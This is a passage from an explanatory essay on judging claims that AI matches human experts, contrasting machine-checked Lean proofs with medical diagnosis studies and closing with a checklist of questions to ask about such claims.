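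Lean makes every step of a proof explicit. A mathematician writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, and the proof has to be in the same language. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether the proof came from a professor or from a model that had produced 1,000 wrong proofs first.

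Anyone can therefore download the file and run the check without trusting the company. They still have to read the theorem to check that it matches the company's claim, and confirm that the proof uses only the standard axioms. Both take far less work than checking the proof by hand. Nobody has to choose a human comparator, recruit judges or collect enough cases. The model also could not have memorised the answer to a problem that had been open for more than a century.

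A verified proof establishes that the theorem is true, but not how often the model fails, how much help it had or what it cost. One success is enough to support the claim "Our AI proved this theorem," but "Our AI matches mathematicians" is a claim about how often the AI succeeds. Like any claim to match human experts, it needs a fair sample of problems and a comparison with the experts.

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. The closest substitute is a diagnosis confirmed by a biopsy or the later course of the illness, which takes time and can still be wrong. A story about a chatbot that identified a rare disease after years of failed appointments may be true, but it shows only that the model can do this once. A patient deciding whether to trust it needs to know how often it is right.

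### The opposite mistake

Babylon's critics showed that its study was weak, but they did not show that its software was bad. Suppose someone in 2018 thought there was a 20% chance that such software could match a GP on written cases. If Babylon's test would have produced impressive numbers whether or not the software was that good, the result should have left the estimate at about 20%. The estimate could reasonably have dropped a little, though not to zero, because a company with an excellent product has a strong incentive to run a test that proves it. Babylon's larger study in 2020 did support parity with doctors on written cases.

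In 2018, the Royal College of GPs predicted that software would never be able to do a doctor's work. MAI-DxO and OpenAI's o1 have since outperformed doctors at diagnosing diseases from written information. The college may still be right about the rest of a GP's work, but it made a mistake by judging all future software by what existed in 2018.

Unflattering studies can have the same faults as flattering ones. The alarming under-triage rate for ChatGPT Health came from only four vignettes, and Google chose prompts for its study that models had already failed. Both studies are useful, but headlines saying AI "can't recognise an emergency" or "can't count mugs" misuse them as badly as Babylon's publicity misused its exam score.

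Negative findings also go out of date faster than positive ones, because newer models often gain abilities and rarely lose them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, though with changed settings. Bean and colleagues' experiment with the public used models from 2024, so it does not measure today's chatbots.

Too much distrust can also harm patients. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial in Kenya, clinicians often disregarded AI alerts that experts judged to be sound. People who dismiss every company's claim won't be misled by another one like Babylon's, but they will also ignore tools that work.

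### Questions to ask

These questions apply equally to a claim that AI matches experts and to a claim that it doesn't.

- What did the model actually produce, and how much of the expert's job is that?
- Who chose the tasks, and what did they leave out?
- Who were the human experts, how long did they have, and could they look things up or ask a colleague?
- What would two equally good experts score against each other under the same rules?
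- How bad were the failures, and would asking again have fixed them?
- Can outsiders test the version that people use, and publish the results without the company's approval?
- Which model was it, and how old is the result?
- If this study did not exist, what would the other evidence suggest?
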